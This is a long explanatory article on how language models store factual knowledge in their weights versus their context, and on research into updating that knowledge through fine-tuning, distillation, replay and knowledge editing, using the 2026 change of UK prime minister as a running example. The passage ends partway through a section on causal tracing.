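# Whether language models can update their internal knowledge after training, and how outsiders could tell

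## Where a language model keeps what it knows

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that its developer sets during training. In ordinary products, the weights stay the same until the developer releases a new version, so the model becomes outdated as the world changes. A developer can bring its answers up to date by changing the weights, or by leaving them unchanged and supplying newer text with each question. The results can look identical to a user, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a model has learned anything.

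The correct answer to "Who is prime minister of the United Kingdom?" changed on 20 July 2026, when Keir Starmer resigned and Andy Burnham formed a government (Frayer, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*). Burnham is the seventh prime minister in ten years (Schumacher, 2026, *UK: Andy Burnham takes office as seventh PM in 10 years*), so the text that models train on contains many answers that used to be right.

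### From a question to an answer

Before a model can process the question, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The ratio of tokens to words depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* equates a million tokens to roughly 555,000 words for the company's recent Claude models and 750,000 for older ones.

Given the tokens of "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", the model combines them with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Out comes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

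$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at $T = 1$ the model gives "Keir" a probability of 90%, "Rishi" 8% and "Andy" 2%. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. About one answer in fifty will therefore begin with "Andy" by chance.

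Temperature changes those odds without changing the weights. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "Keir" rises to about 99%. At $T = 2$, it drops to 69% and "Andy" rises from 2% to 10%, so a single surprising answer is weak evidence of what the model has stored. At $T = 0$, the software always picks the top-scoring token.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability. In the example, "Keir" has a log-probability of −0.11 and "Andy" one of −3.91. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Log-probabilities can also show changes too small to notice in the model's answers. If "Andy" went from 2% to 4%, its log-probability would rise from −3.91 to −3.22, while nearly every answer would still name Starmer.

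Training uses the same quantity. The developer runs the model on existing text and checks what probability it gave to each token that actually came next. An optimizer, the program that does the adjusting, then moves every weight $w$ a small step in the direction that would have made the actual token likelier:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\left(-\log p_{\text{actual}}\right)$$

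Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the developer averages over large batches of text before each step. After training on enough sentences in which "Keir" follows "Prime Minister", the model assigns "Keir" a high probability in that position. This tendency comes from the weights taken together, and the file has no separate entry for the British head of government that someone could look up and overwrite. Knowledge editing (changing selected weights to alter one fact) is therefore a research problem in its own right.

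A model's weights can also hold only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, on datasets of increasing size. They counted only what a model had retained about its particular dataset, excluding whatever it could work out from general patterns in the data. Memorization grew with the data until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 675 megabytes for the largest of these models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with an earlier figure of about 2 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from synthetic facts, and gives a range of 2 to 4. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The 3.6-bit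 figure may not apply to today's leading models, which are far larger than the ones measured. But they surely have some limit too, so a fact can appear in a model's training text and still be missing from its weights.

### Why a conversation teaches the model nothing

Developers train language models in stages. In the model report on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes pretraining Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets to give it language ability, followed by "substantial post-training" to make it a useful and well-behaved assistant. Both stages change the weights, as does fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. The weights stop changing when training ends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train,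 freeze, evaluate, deploy.

When a deployed model answers a question, it computes probabilities from its weights and the input tokens without changing the weights. It also produces temporary values, which the software caches to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the information in these values activation memory. These values let the model use what was typed earlier in a conversation, so if a user types that Burnham is now prime minister, the model can answer accordingly for the rest of that conversation. A new conversation starts without that sentence, and the model returns to its old answer. To learn the fact, the model would need a second computation that works backward from an error to find each weight's share in it, and then a step that changes the weights, but ordinary serving software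 does neither.

There are practical reasons for keeping conversations separate from the weights. Many people use the same weights, so if conversations altered them, one user's false claim could end up in everyone's answers. Testing also depends on this separation. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, safety evaluators examine a fixed model, and their findings hold until the developer next changes it.

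Conversations can still affect weights, but more slowly, by becoming training data. Anthropic lists, among the possible training data for Sonnet 5.5, user data from feedback or bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. A conversation held in spring may help shape a model released in autumn, but it doesn't change the model that took part in it. All of this describes what companies normally do, and users largely have to take it on trust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says there is little transparency about how often companies update the models they serve.

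### Weights and context

A language model's internal knowledge is everything it can state and use from its weights alone, with nothing supplied in the prompt. Its context is all the text it receives when it answers, including the user's question, search results, stored notes about the user and instructions from the provider that the user never sees. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of ways to supply models with information, defines context as the "visible token sequence" during generation, where "visible" means visible to the model. Confusingly, the survey also calls what the weights hold "parametric context". Researchers more often call it parametric knowledge, as Augenstein (2026) does in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

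Retrieval means fetching documents from a search engine or database and placing them in the context. When asked about the prime minister, a model with web search can issue a query, and software adds the resulting news reports to the context. Because "Andy Burnham" now appears several times in the input, the same weights give "Andy" a very high probability. Without the search, the probability falls back to where it was. A model with search can thus report this morning's news even though its weights hold nothing about it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that text in the prompt "still lives outside the parameters", and the model must process it again for every new query.

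Putting new information in a model's context does not add it to the weights, even when the context is large. GPT-6 Astra, for example, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input and can use web search and file search as separate tools, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Retrieval is popular partly because it leaves the weights unchanged. In *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025) compared it with methods that modify the weights and found that, of their three approaches, only retrieval works when the user cannot access the model's weights.

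Hidden instructions can change a model's answers substantially. Anthropic tested how often Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges other points of view on political topics. It did so 41.4% of the time through the company's programming interface, with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on the claude.ai website, where it has standing instructions to be even-handed. Someone who compared the results without knowing about the instructions might well conclude that they came from different models.

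Augenstein reports that models often ignore the context when it conflicts with what they absorbed in training, so a model given an article about Burnham may still answer "Keir Starmer". The answer alone therefore does not prove what the weights hold or what the context contained.

To measure a model's internal knowledge, a tester has to remove its other sources of information. Anthropic did this by asking factual questions on 41 subjects without web access and marking each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more right than its predecessor and also slightly more wrong. Anthropic can be sure of what the model received because it controls its own servers, but an outsider who runs the same test has to trust that the provider added nothing to the model's input.

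### What a cutoff date means

Providers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, which is the date they say its training data ends. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 for Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the company began releasing the model on 3 September, at first only to businesses. Burnham had taken office 45 days earlier. If the stated date is right and covers every stage of training, Astra's weights held an outdated answer on its release day, and the model needs search or other added text to give the current one.

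Anthropic distinguishes a model's training data cutoff, the end of the range of data it used, from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. For the newer Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives June 2026 for both. One likely cause of a gap between the two dates is that people keep writing about a month's events for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered when the developer collects the data. Researchers can estimate a model's effective cutoff by testing what it knows month by month, and the date they find may not match the published one.

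New versions of a language model do not always have newer knowledge. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the same training date, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

### Three questions, and what an observer can see

Did the weights change? Did the knowledge change? Can an outsider show either one? People tend to run these together, and the answers come apart easily. Suppose a provider starts with a model whose weights favor Starmer and then does one of the following:

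| What the provider does | Weights | Internal knowledge of who is prime minister | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on web search | Same | Same | Burnham |
| Names Burnham in the hidden instructions | Same | Same | Burnham |
| Trains the model to be more polite | Changed | Same | Starmer |
| Trains the model on news from July 2026 | Changed | Changed, if the training works | Burnham |

Three of the four actions put the same name on the user's screen, but only one of them involves learning. The polite model is the reverse case, because its weights are different but its answer doesn't show it.

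How much an outsider can establish depends on what they can observe. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download two versions and compare them number by number, which settles the first question. They can also run each version on their own machine with no search and no hidden instructions, which makes the second question far easier to test.

Log-probabilities give a narrower view. An observer who can request them sees the odds behind an answer, and would notice if the probability of "Andy" rose from 2% to 4%. The most capable commercial models often don't provide them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities and the temperature setting unless they set "reasoning effort", which controls how much working-out a model does before it answers, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but Astra does not.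 Anthropic's interface for requests written for OpenAI's software ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Most unsupported settings there produce no error message, so a careless tester might not notice that the request was ignored.

The remaining case is an observer who sees only the text, as nearly everyone who uses Astra does. They can still estimate the probability of a given answer by asking the same question many times and counting. But telling 2% from 4% with the usual statistical confidence takes roughly 1,100 answers before the suspected change and as many after it, and even then a shift in the count could come from new hidden instructions rather than changed weights. Text does carry some information about the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates how many parameters a closed model has from its answers to factual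 questions alone, on the premise that a model with more weights can hold more facts.

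## Teaching new facts by further training

The direct way to change a model's answer from "Keir" to "Andy" is to train it further on text that contains the new name. With enough steps, the model will complete the training sentence correctly. It is harder to get the model to use the fact in sentences that weren't in the training text, and harder still to add one fact after another without losing the earlier ones.

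### What one update does

Suppose the training text is "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham". The training program runs the model on everything before "Andy" and gets the same invented probabilities as before: 90% for "Keir", 8% for "Rishi" and 2% for "Andy". The loss at this position is −log 0.02, or about 3.91. To lower it, the optimizer needs to know which way to move each token's score $z_i$, and the formula is short:

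$$\text{push on } z_i = t_i - p_i$$

$t_i$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token, so the push is the target minus the prediction. "Andy" gets +0.98, "Keir" −0.90 and "Rishi" −0.08. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the probability of "Andy" would rise from 2% to 11% after one step, 35% after two and about 60% after three. The pushes weaken as the prediction nears the target. Although the training text never mentioned Rishi Sunak, the probability of "Rishi" would also rise, to 17% after two steps, because "Keir" falls so far.

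A real optimizer can change the scores only by changing the weights behind them, and those weights also help produce answers about other countries, other politicians and other people called Andy. The loss contains no term for those answers, so they can change too. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on something new destroys earlier knowledge or skill.

### Which text, and which weights

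Continued pretraining means further training of a finished model on large amounts of ordinary text, such as a month of news. Every token counts toward the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Static Models*, writes it as

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs instead, each with a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$. Only the response counts:

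$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The developer decides separately which weights may move. In full fine-tuning, all of them may. A LoRA adapter (the name is short for low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

The loss stays the same, but the optimizer changes only $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter, in which $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, holds about 131,000. After training, the developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, which leaves a model of the original size and shape. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a small Qwen model in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, where LoRA trained about 9 million numbers and full fine-tuning about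 494 million. Knowledge editing is even more selective and often calculates a rank-one change to a few chosen matrices.

### Distilling a prompt into the weights

A model with a fact in its prompt can usually answer questions about it. Context distillation uses that ability to produce the training signal. The developer makes two copies of one model. The teacher has the fact in its prompt, and the student doesn't. Both get the same question, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position in the answer. The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

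$$D(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The divergence is zero only when teacher and student agree completely. The reverse KL divergence, $D(p_S \,\|\, p_T)$, swaps the two and uses the student's probabilities as the weights. The developer must also choose whether the teacher writes the answers (off-policy distillation) or the student does (on-policy distillation). *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) avoids generating answers. Its method splits a document in two, shows only the teacher the first part, and compares the two models' predictions on the second.

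These choices matter a great deal for new facts. Under the forward divergence, the push on a token's score is $p_T - p_S$. Under the reverse divergence it is

$$p_S \left[\log\frac{p_T}{p_S} + D(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\right]$$

and the $p_S$ in front makes it tiny for any token that the student considers unlikely. Suppose the teacher gives "Andy" 95% and the student gives it 2%. The forward push is 0.93 and the reverse push about 0.14. If the student starts at 0.01%, the forward push is 0.95 and the reverse push about 0.001. New facts consist largely of such unlikely tokens.

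*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) tested this with documents listing 64 random codes, which no model could know in advance. In the easiest setting, students trained with the forward loss learned the codes within 100 steps, while those trained with the reverse loss were still improving at step 400. Letting the student write the answers caused a separate problem. If the code is ABCD and the student begins with X, the rest of its answer follows X, so it gets no practice at continuing from A. It therefore has to learn the code from front to back, and with the forward loss it failed to do so for codes longer than a few dozen tokens.

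The same ranking appeared with real documents. Cho's team trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of twenty scientific papers and scored its answers by word overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 1. Without this training, the model scored 0.148. On-policy distillation with the reverse loss raised the score to 0.390, off-policy distillation with the forward loss to 0.442, and ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers to 0.485. The team's method, which uses the teacher and the forward loss wherever the two models disagree strongly, reached 0.558. With the paper placed in the prompt instead, the model scored 0.764.

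### Why one wording is not enough

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, invented 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. They trained small models on either one or five short biographies per person and tested them with wordings the models had not seen for that person. The models gave exactly the right answer 81% to 83% of the time with five biographies, depending on the model, but only about 3% of the time with one. The one-biography models had fitted their training text, getting the first token of an answer right about 96% of the time, but this fell to about 15% on new wordings.

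Wang's team explains this through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it predicts the next one. In their mathematical analysis, the model learns to attend to words that narrow down the answer. If each person appears in only one phrasing, the phrasing partly reveals the answer, and the model learns to rely on it. A phrasing that appears with many people and many answers reveals little, so the model attends to the person's name instead. The trained models' attention patterns fit this explanation.

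Raw text therefore teaches facts poorly even when the model sees it many times. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025 and trained Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data ended before those events. After continued pretraining on the articles, the model got every detail right on only 9% of test questions. When they instead fine-tuned it on question–answer pairs generated from the articles, which contained roughly five times as much text as the originals, the score rose to 80%. Their own on-policy form of context distillation reached 89%, close to the 91% the model scored with the right article in its prompt.

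They also asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. The model answered 7% of these correctly after continued pretraining, 80% after fine-tuning and 98% after distillation. Cho found that on-policy distillation injects facts badly, but two differences in this experiment remove difficulties that Cho identified. Shenfeld's team found that the forward loss worked best in practice, although their theory pointed to the reverse loss, and most answers about disasters are short.

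Someone has to write all these restatements, and in practice another language model does. The cost is modest for one fact. For a month of news it means generating several times as much text as the news contained. (Some systems go further, and the model being updated generates its own training data.)

### Facts that run in one direction

Reversing a statement matters more than other kinds of rewording. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they prompted a model with the description, the correct name was no more likely than a random one, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

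The training loss helps explain this. Training on the sentence about Barrington raises the probability of the film title given her name. The model never has to predict her name given the title in that sentence, so no update raises that probability. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a one-layer model. Training on forward facts fills in the part of the weight matrix that maps names to descriptions, but every candidate name ends up with the same score for the reverse question.

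The reversal curse does not apply to facts in the prompt, which a model can usually answer questions about in either direction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence has a valid reverse, so a fair test must use the correct inverse relation and not just swap the two names. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used synthetic facts that kept word order separate from meaning. It traced the reversal failure to left-to-right training and found no failure to understand inverse relations.

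Most remedies add training data in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact. Ma's team instead added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they changed the solution that training reached. A model with a billion parameters went from reversing almost no facts correctly to reversing 50%.

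Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such fixes do inside the model. Ordinary next-token training scored near 0% on reversed facts, even when most of the other facts in the training set appeared in both directions. They then preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so the model sometimes had to predict the first name from what followed. Accuracy rose to 99.5% on a simple artificial dataset, 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words. When they never blanked out the first name, accuracy fell back to 0%. The model's internal values for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, which suggests it had stored them as separate entries.

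An update about Burnham therefore needs some sentences that start with the office and others that start with his name. Otherwise, the model may answer "Who is prime minister?" correctly but fail to answer "What office does Andy Burnham hold?"

### Slow learning and invented answers

Fine-tuning usually brings out what a model already knows much faster than it adds new knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't, and the model learned the unknown ones substantially more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to questions about its existing knowledge, and the increase was roughly linear in the number of unknown examples learned. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that later studies found the same effect in long answers and in individual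 claims within instruction data.

Part of the slowness comes from misplaced confidence. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein et al., 2025) studied models trained on facts about invented people. As soon as the models had learned facts about some of these people, they also gave confident wrong answers about people they had not been trained on. Fine-tuning on new people had to undo that confidence first, which took many steps, while knowledge of the original people declined quickly.

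Researchers disagree about why training on new facts makes models more likely to invent answers. The simplest explanation is imitation: a model trained to answer questions whose answers it doesn't have may learn to produce a plausible answer whenever it is in that position. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) offers another explanation, with evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Both could be true, but the most informative experiment so far points to interference between similar things. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece. It then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used a meaningless label like "Loc_fcfb42" instead, this didn't happen, even with many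 new facts. If imitation were the only cause, both kinds of name should have led to mistakes. The damage grew with the overlap between new and stored facts, so adding a new prime minister to a model that already contains dozens could cause errors.

### Twenty facts in a row

Most of these experiments add their facts in one batch. To stay current, a model would have to learn facts as they arrive, with each update changing weights that earlier updates had already changed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this by writing twenty invented facts into Qwen3 models one at a time. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a fresh rank-16 LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before training the next.

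The study compared two kinds of training data. In the repeated condition, the model saw the same statement repeatedly in two fixed formats. In the varied condition, it saw 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a scenario, and contrasts with the common belief that the fact contradicts. In both conditions, new questions tested whether the model could recall the fact, recognize it in other words, apply it, combine it with other knowledge, or contrast it with what is normally true.

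The researchers graded each answer strictly and leniently. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Stating the melting rule was enough to pass the lenient grade, but the strict grade required concluding that the vessel would melt. The gap between the two grades shows how often a model can recite a fact without using it. After training on a single fact, the gap was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 with varied examples. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not consistently help with the harder questions. At that longer length, 24 varied prompts that covered only recall and restatement cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the benefit did not depend on showing the model examples of how to apply the fact.

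The difference was larger after training on all twenty facts. When O'Neill's team tested the first nineteen, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly by the strict standard, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Distillation fell in between, although it used the same varied prompts. The off-policy version retained 13%, on-policy with the forward loss 27%, and on-policy with the reverse loss 31%. This is nearly the opposite of Cho's ranking, but Cho's team measured how much of a document a model absorbed in one round of training, while O'Neill's measured how much survived nineteen further rounds. A weak update probably does better on the second test because it disturbs less of what the model learned earlier.

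To find out what decides whether a fact survives, the team wrote one original fact and then ten later ones, and varied the training data for each separately. These are the strict scores on the original fact:

| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original fact: repeated statement** | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| **Original fact: varied examples** | 7.8% | 44.2% |

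The way the original fact was taught made no clear difference to whether the model retained it. Switching to varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the original by 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). So a developer can't protect a fact by teaching it especially well, because retention depends on every later update.

The facts the model failed on seemed to be only partly erased. O'Neill's team tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact. In the repeated condition, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact after the twentieth write, yet a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. Log-probabilities can therefore reveal an update that the model's answers no longer show. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a fact written later, so newer facts were apparently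 crowding out older ones.

Overlap between adapters did not fully explain the crowding. The team added a penalty that forced successive adapters to work in closer to separate directions. Measured overlap fell by more than half, but the score on questions that required applying or combining the facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

The paper lists several limits. The facts are invented, and most contradict information already in the model, which may make them unusually hard to learn. The evidence for lost access is indirect because it rests on the log-probability of one statement per fact. Most seriously, the experiments did not control the size of the updates. Repeating one sentence for 24 steps changed the weights more than training on 24 varied examples did, so part of the gap between 1% and 46% may come from smaller updates rather than variety itself. The same doubt applies to the finding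 about later facts. The models were also small, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may have more room for new facts.

Even the better method, training on varied examples, damaged the model's general abilities. After the 4-billion-parameter model was taught twenty facts this way, its score on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. This broader decline makes it hard to tell how much of the lost recall was specific to the facts.

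### Why old knowledge goes, and how to keep it

Wang and colleagues offer a theory of why this happens, based on a model with a single layer. In this model, each word of a question adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible answer. Training moves these contributions by the target minus the prediction, as in the prime minister example. If the model is trained only on the new text, the contributions eventually settle at values that depend only on that text, so this simplified model loses the old facts entirely.

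One classic defense penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier knowledge:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + c\sum_j m_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{old}})^2$$

$\theta_j$ is a weight, $\theta_j^{\text{old}}$ is its value before the new training, $m_j$ is its estimated importance, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The theory predicts that the penalty will slow forgetting but not reduce the final amount, because some weights have almost no measured importance and can change with almost no penalty. When Wang's team tried the penalty on multi-layer models, old knowledge declined more slowly at first but eventually reached the same low level as without it.

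Replay, which mixes old training text in with the new, does change the end point. If a share $\alpha$ of the mixture is new, each word's target becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{old answers} + \alpha\cdot\text{new answers}$$

so the old answers keep some weight however long training continues. In the biography experiments, replay preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge even when it made up only 10% of the text. Touching on many old facts once worked better than covering half of them twice.

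Outsiders rarely have a model's original training data, and even its developer may not want to store and reuse all of it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed that the model can supply a substitute. They had it generate text from an empty prompt before the new training began, and then penalized any change in its predictions on that text:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{now}})$$

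This penalty applies to the model's outputs rather than to how far its weights move, so Wang's negative result does not cover it. Marek's team taught Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on science and general knowledge, but adding the penalty prevented almost all of that loss. Training directly on another model's pretraining text, without the penalty, made forgetting worse. High learning rates normally cause more forgetting, but replay let the team use them and so train faster.

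The content of the generated replay also matters. Wang's team prompted the old model with the snippets of each new text that got the most attention, so that it would produce related facts. On the invented biographies, with replay making up half the training mixture, this raised exact recall of old facts to 30%, from 6% with an earlier method of generating replay, but lowered recall of the new facts from 85% to 71%. The gains on real data were smaller. On one set of real facts, accuracy on old knowledge rose from 24.4% without replay to 27.6%, while accuracy on the new facts fell by about one point.

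Replay can interfere with an update when the new fact replaces an old one. Text generated by a model from before July 2026 may well include sentences that name Starmer as prime minister, and training on them reinforces the old fact. A careful developer would have to filter those sentences out.

Another approach makes the new training text more like the model's own writing. *MixSD* (2026) builds each training answer one token at a time, taking some tokens from the model with the fact in its prompt and the rest from the same model without it. The idea is that a model has to change less to learn text like its own than text written by someone else. On a set of invented facts, ordinary fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B all the facts but cut its average on five general benchmarks from 72.2% to 46.1%. With an even mixture of the two sources, the model recalled 97% of the facts and averaged 72.4% on the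 benchmarks. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, had its average fall from 56.5% to 40.3% with MixSD and to 14.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

The distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues relies on the same idea. A model trained this way learned three skills in turn and kept each while learning the next, whereas a model given ordinary fine-tuning lost the earlier ones. The method took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that makes good use of its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. As a side effect, the trained model sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

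Sparse memory fine-tuning limits forgetting by changing very few weights at a time. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model in which a table of a million memory slots replaces part of one layer. The model reads only a few dozen slots for each token. For each batch of training text, the method updates only the slots that the model reads heavily for that batch but rarely for ordinary text. After a 1.3-billion-parameter model was taught 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its score on a separate set of questions dropped by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. With sparse updates, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods.

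Gupta's team tested the same idea on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, after adding memory layers to it. Sparse updates again preserved more of the model's existing knowledge, but the trade-off was less favorable because the model also learned less. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points with sparse updates, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. Accuracy on general trivia fell by 0.4 points with sparse updates, compared with roughly 6 for LoRA and 9 for full fine-tuning.

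The evidence on LoRA itself is mixed. Models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones in both sparse-memory studies, but Marek's team found that a small model learned less and forgot more with LoRA when they taught it mathematics. LoRA limits the form of an update, but the update can still do a lot of harm.

Some forgetting may be unavoidable. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, until it had little capacity left, and then taught it Spanish. Even with replay, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without that loss. Developers often train small models on far more text than their size calls for because small models are cheap to run. Those models may have the least room for anything new.

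## Editing single facts directly in the weights

In ordinary training, an optimizer works out which weights to change. Knowledge editing starts from a theory of where the model stores a fact, picks one or a few weight matrices there and calculates a change to them. Ideally, a developer could change a model's answer from "Keir Starmer" to "Andy Burnham" in seconds, without collecting news to train on or affecting any other answer.

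Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) judge edits by four standards in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. An edited model should give the new answer to the original question (reliability) and to rewordings of it (generalization). It should also answer unrelated questions as it did before (locality) and draw the right conclusions from the new fact (portability).

### Keys and values

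Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Inside the model, a list of numbers called a hidden state stands for each token, and every layer adds something to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward layer then works on each token separately, using two weight matrices:

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad v = W k$$

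Here $x$ is the token's rescaled hidden state, $\sigma$ is a function that suppresses negative numbers, and the model adds the output $v$ back to the hidden state.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats this layer as a store in which $k$ is a key and $v$ is the value filed under it. In this account, when the model processes "Kingdom" in "United Kingdom", the first matrix produces a key that identifies the country. The second matrix, $W$, turns that key into a value that carries facts about the country. Attention in higher layers copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

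One matrix $W$ can hold many key-value pairs, but they interfere with one another. If all the keys were at right angles, $W$ could return the correct value for each. A layer with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand such keys, and a language model stores far more facts than that. The keys therefore overlap, and changing the value stored under one key affects the values returned for others.

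### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Meng's team developed causal tracing to find out which layers matter, and used it on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and recorded every hidden state. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent the subject, "Space Needle", which made the model much less likely to answer correctly. They repeated the noisy run but restored one hidden state to its original value. If "Seattle" became likely again, that hidden state had carried information the answer depended on.

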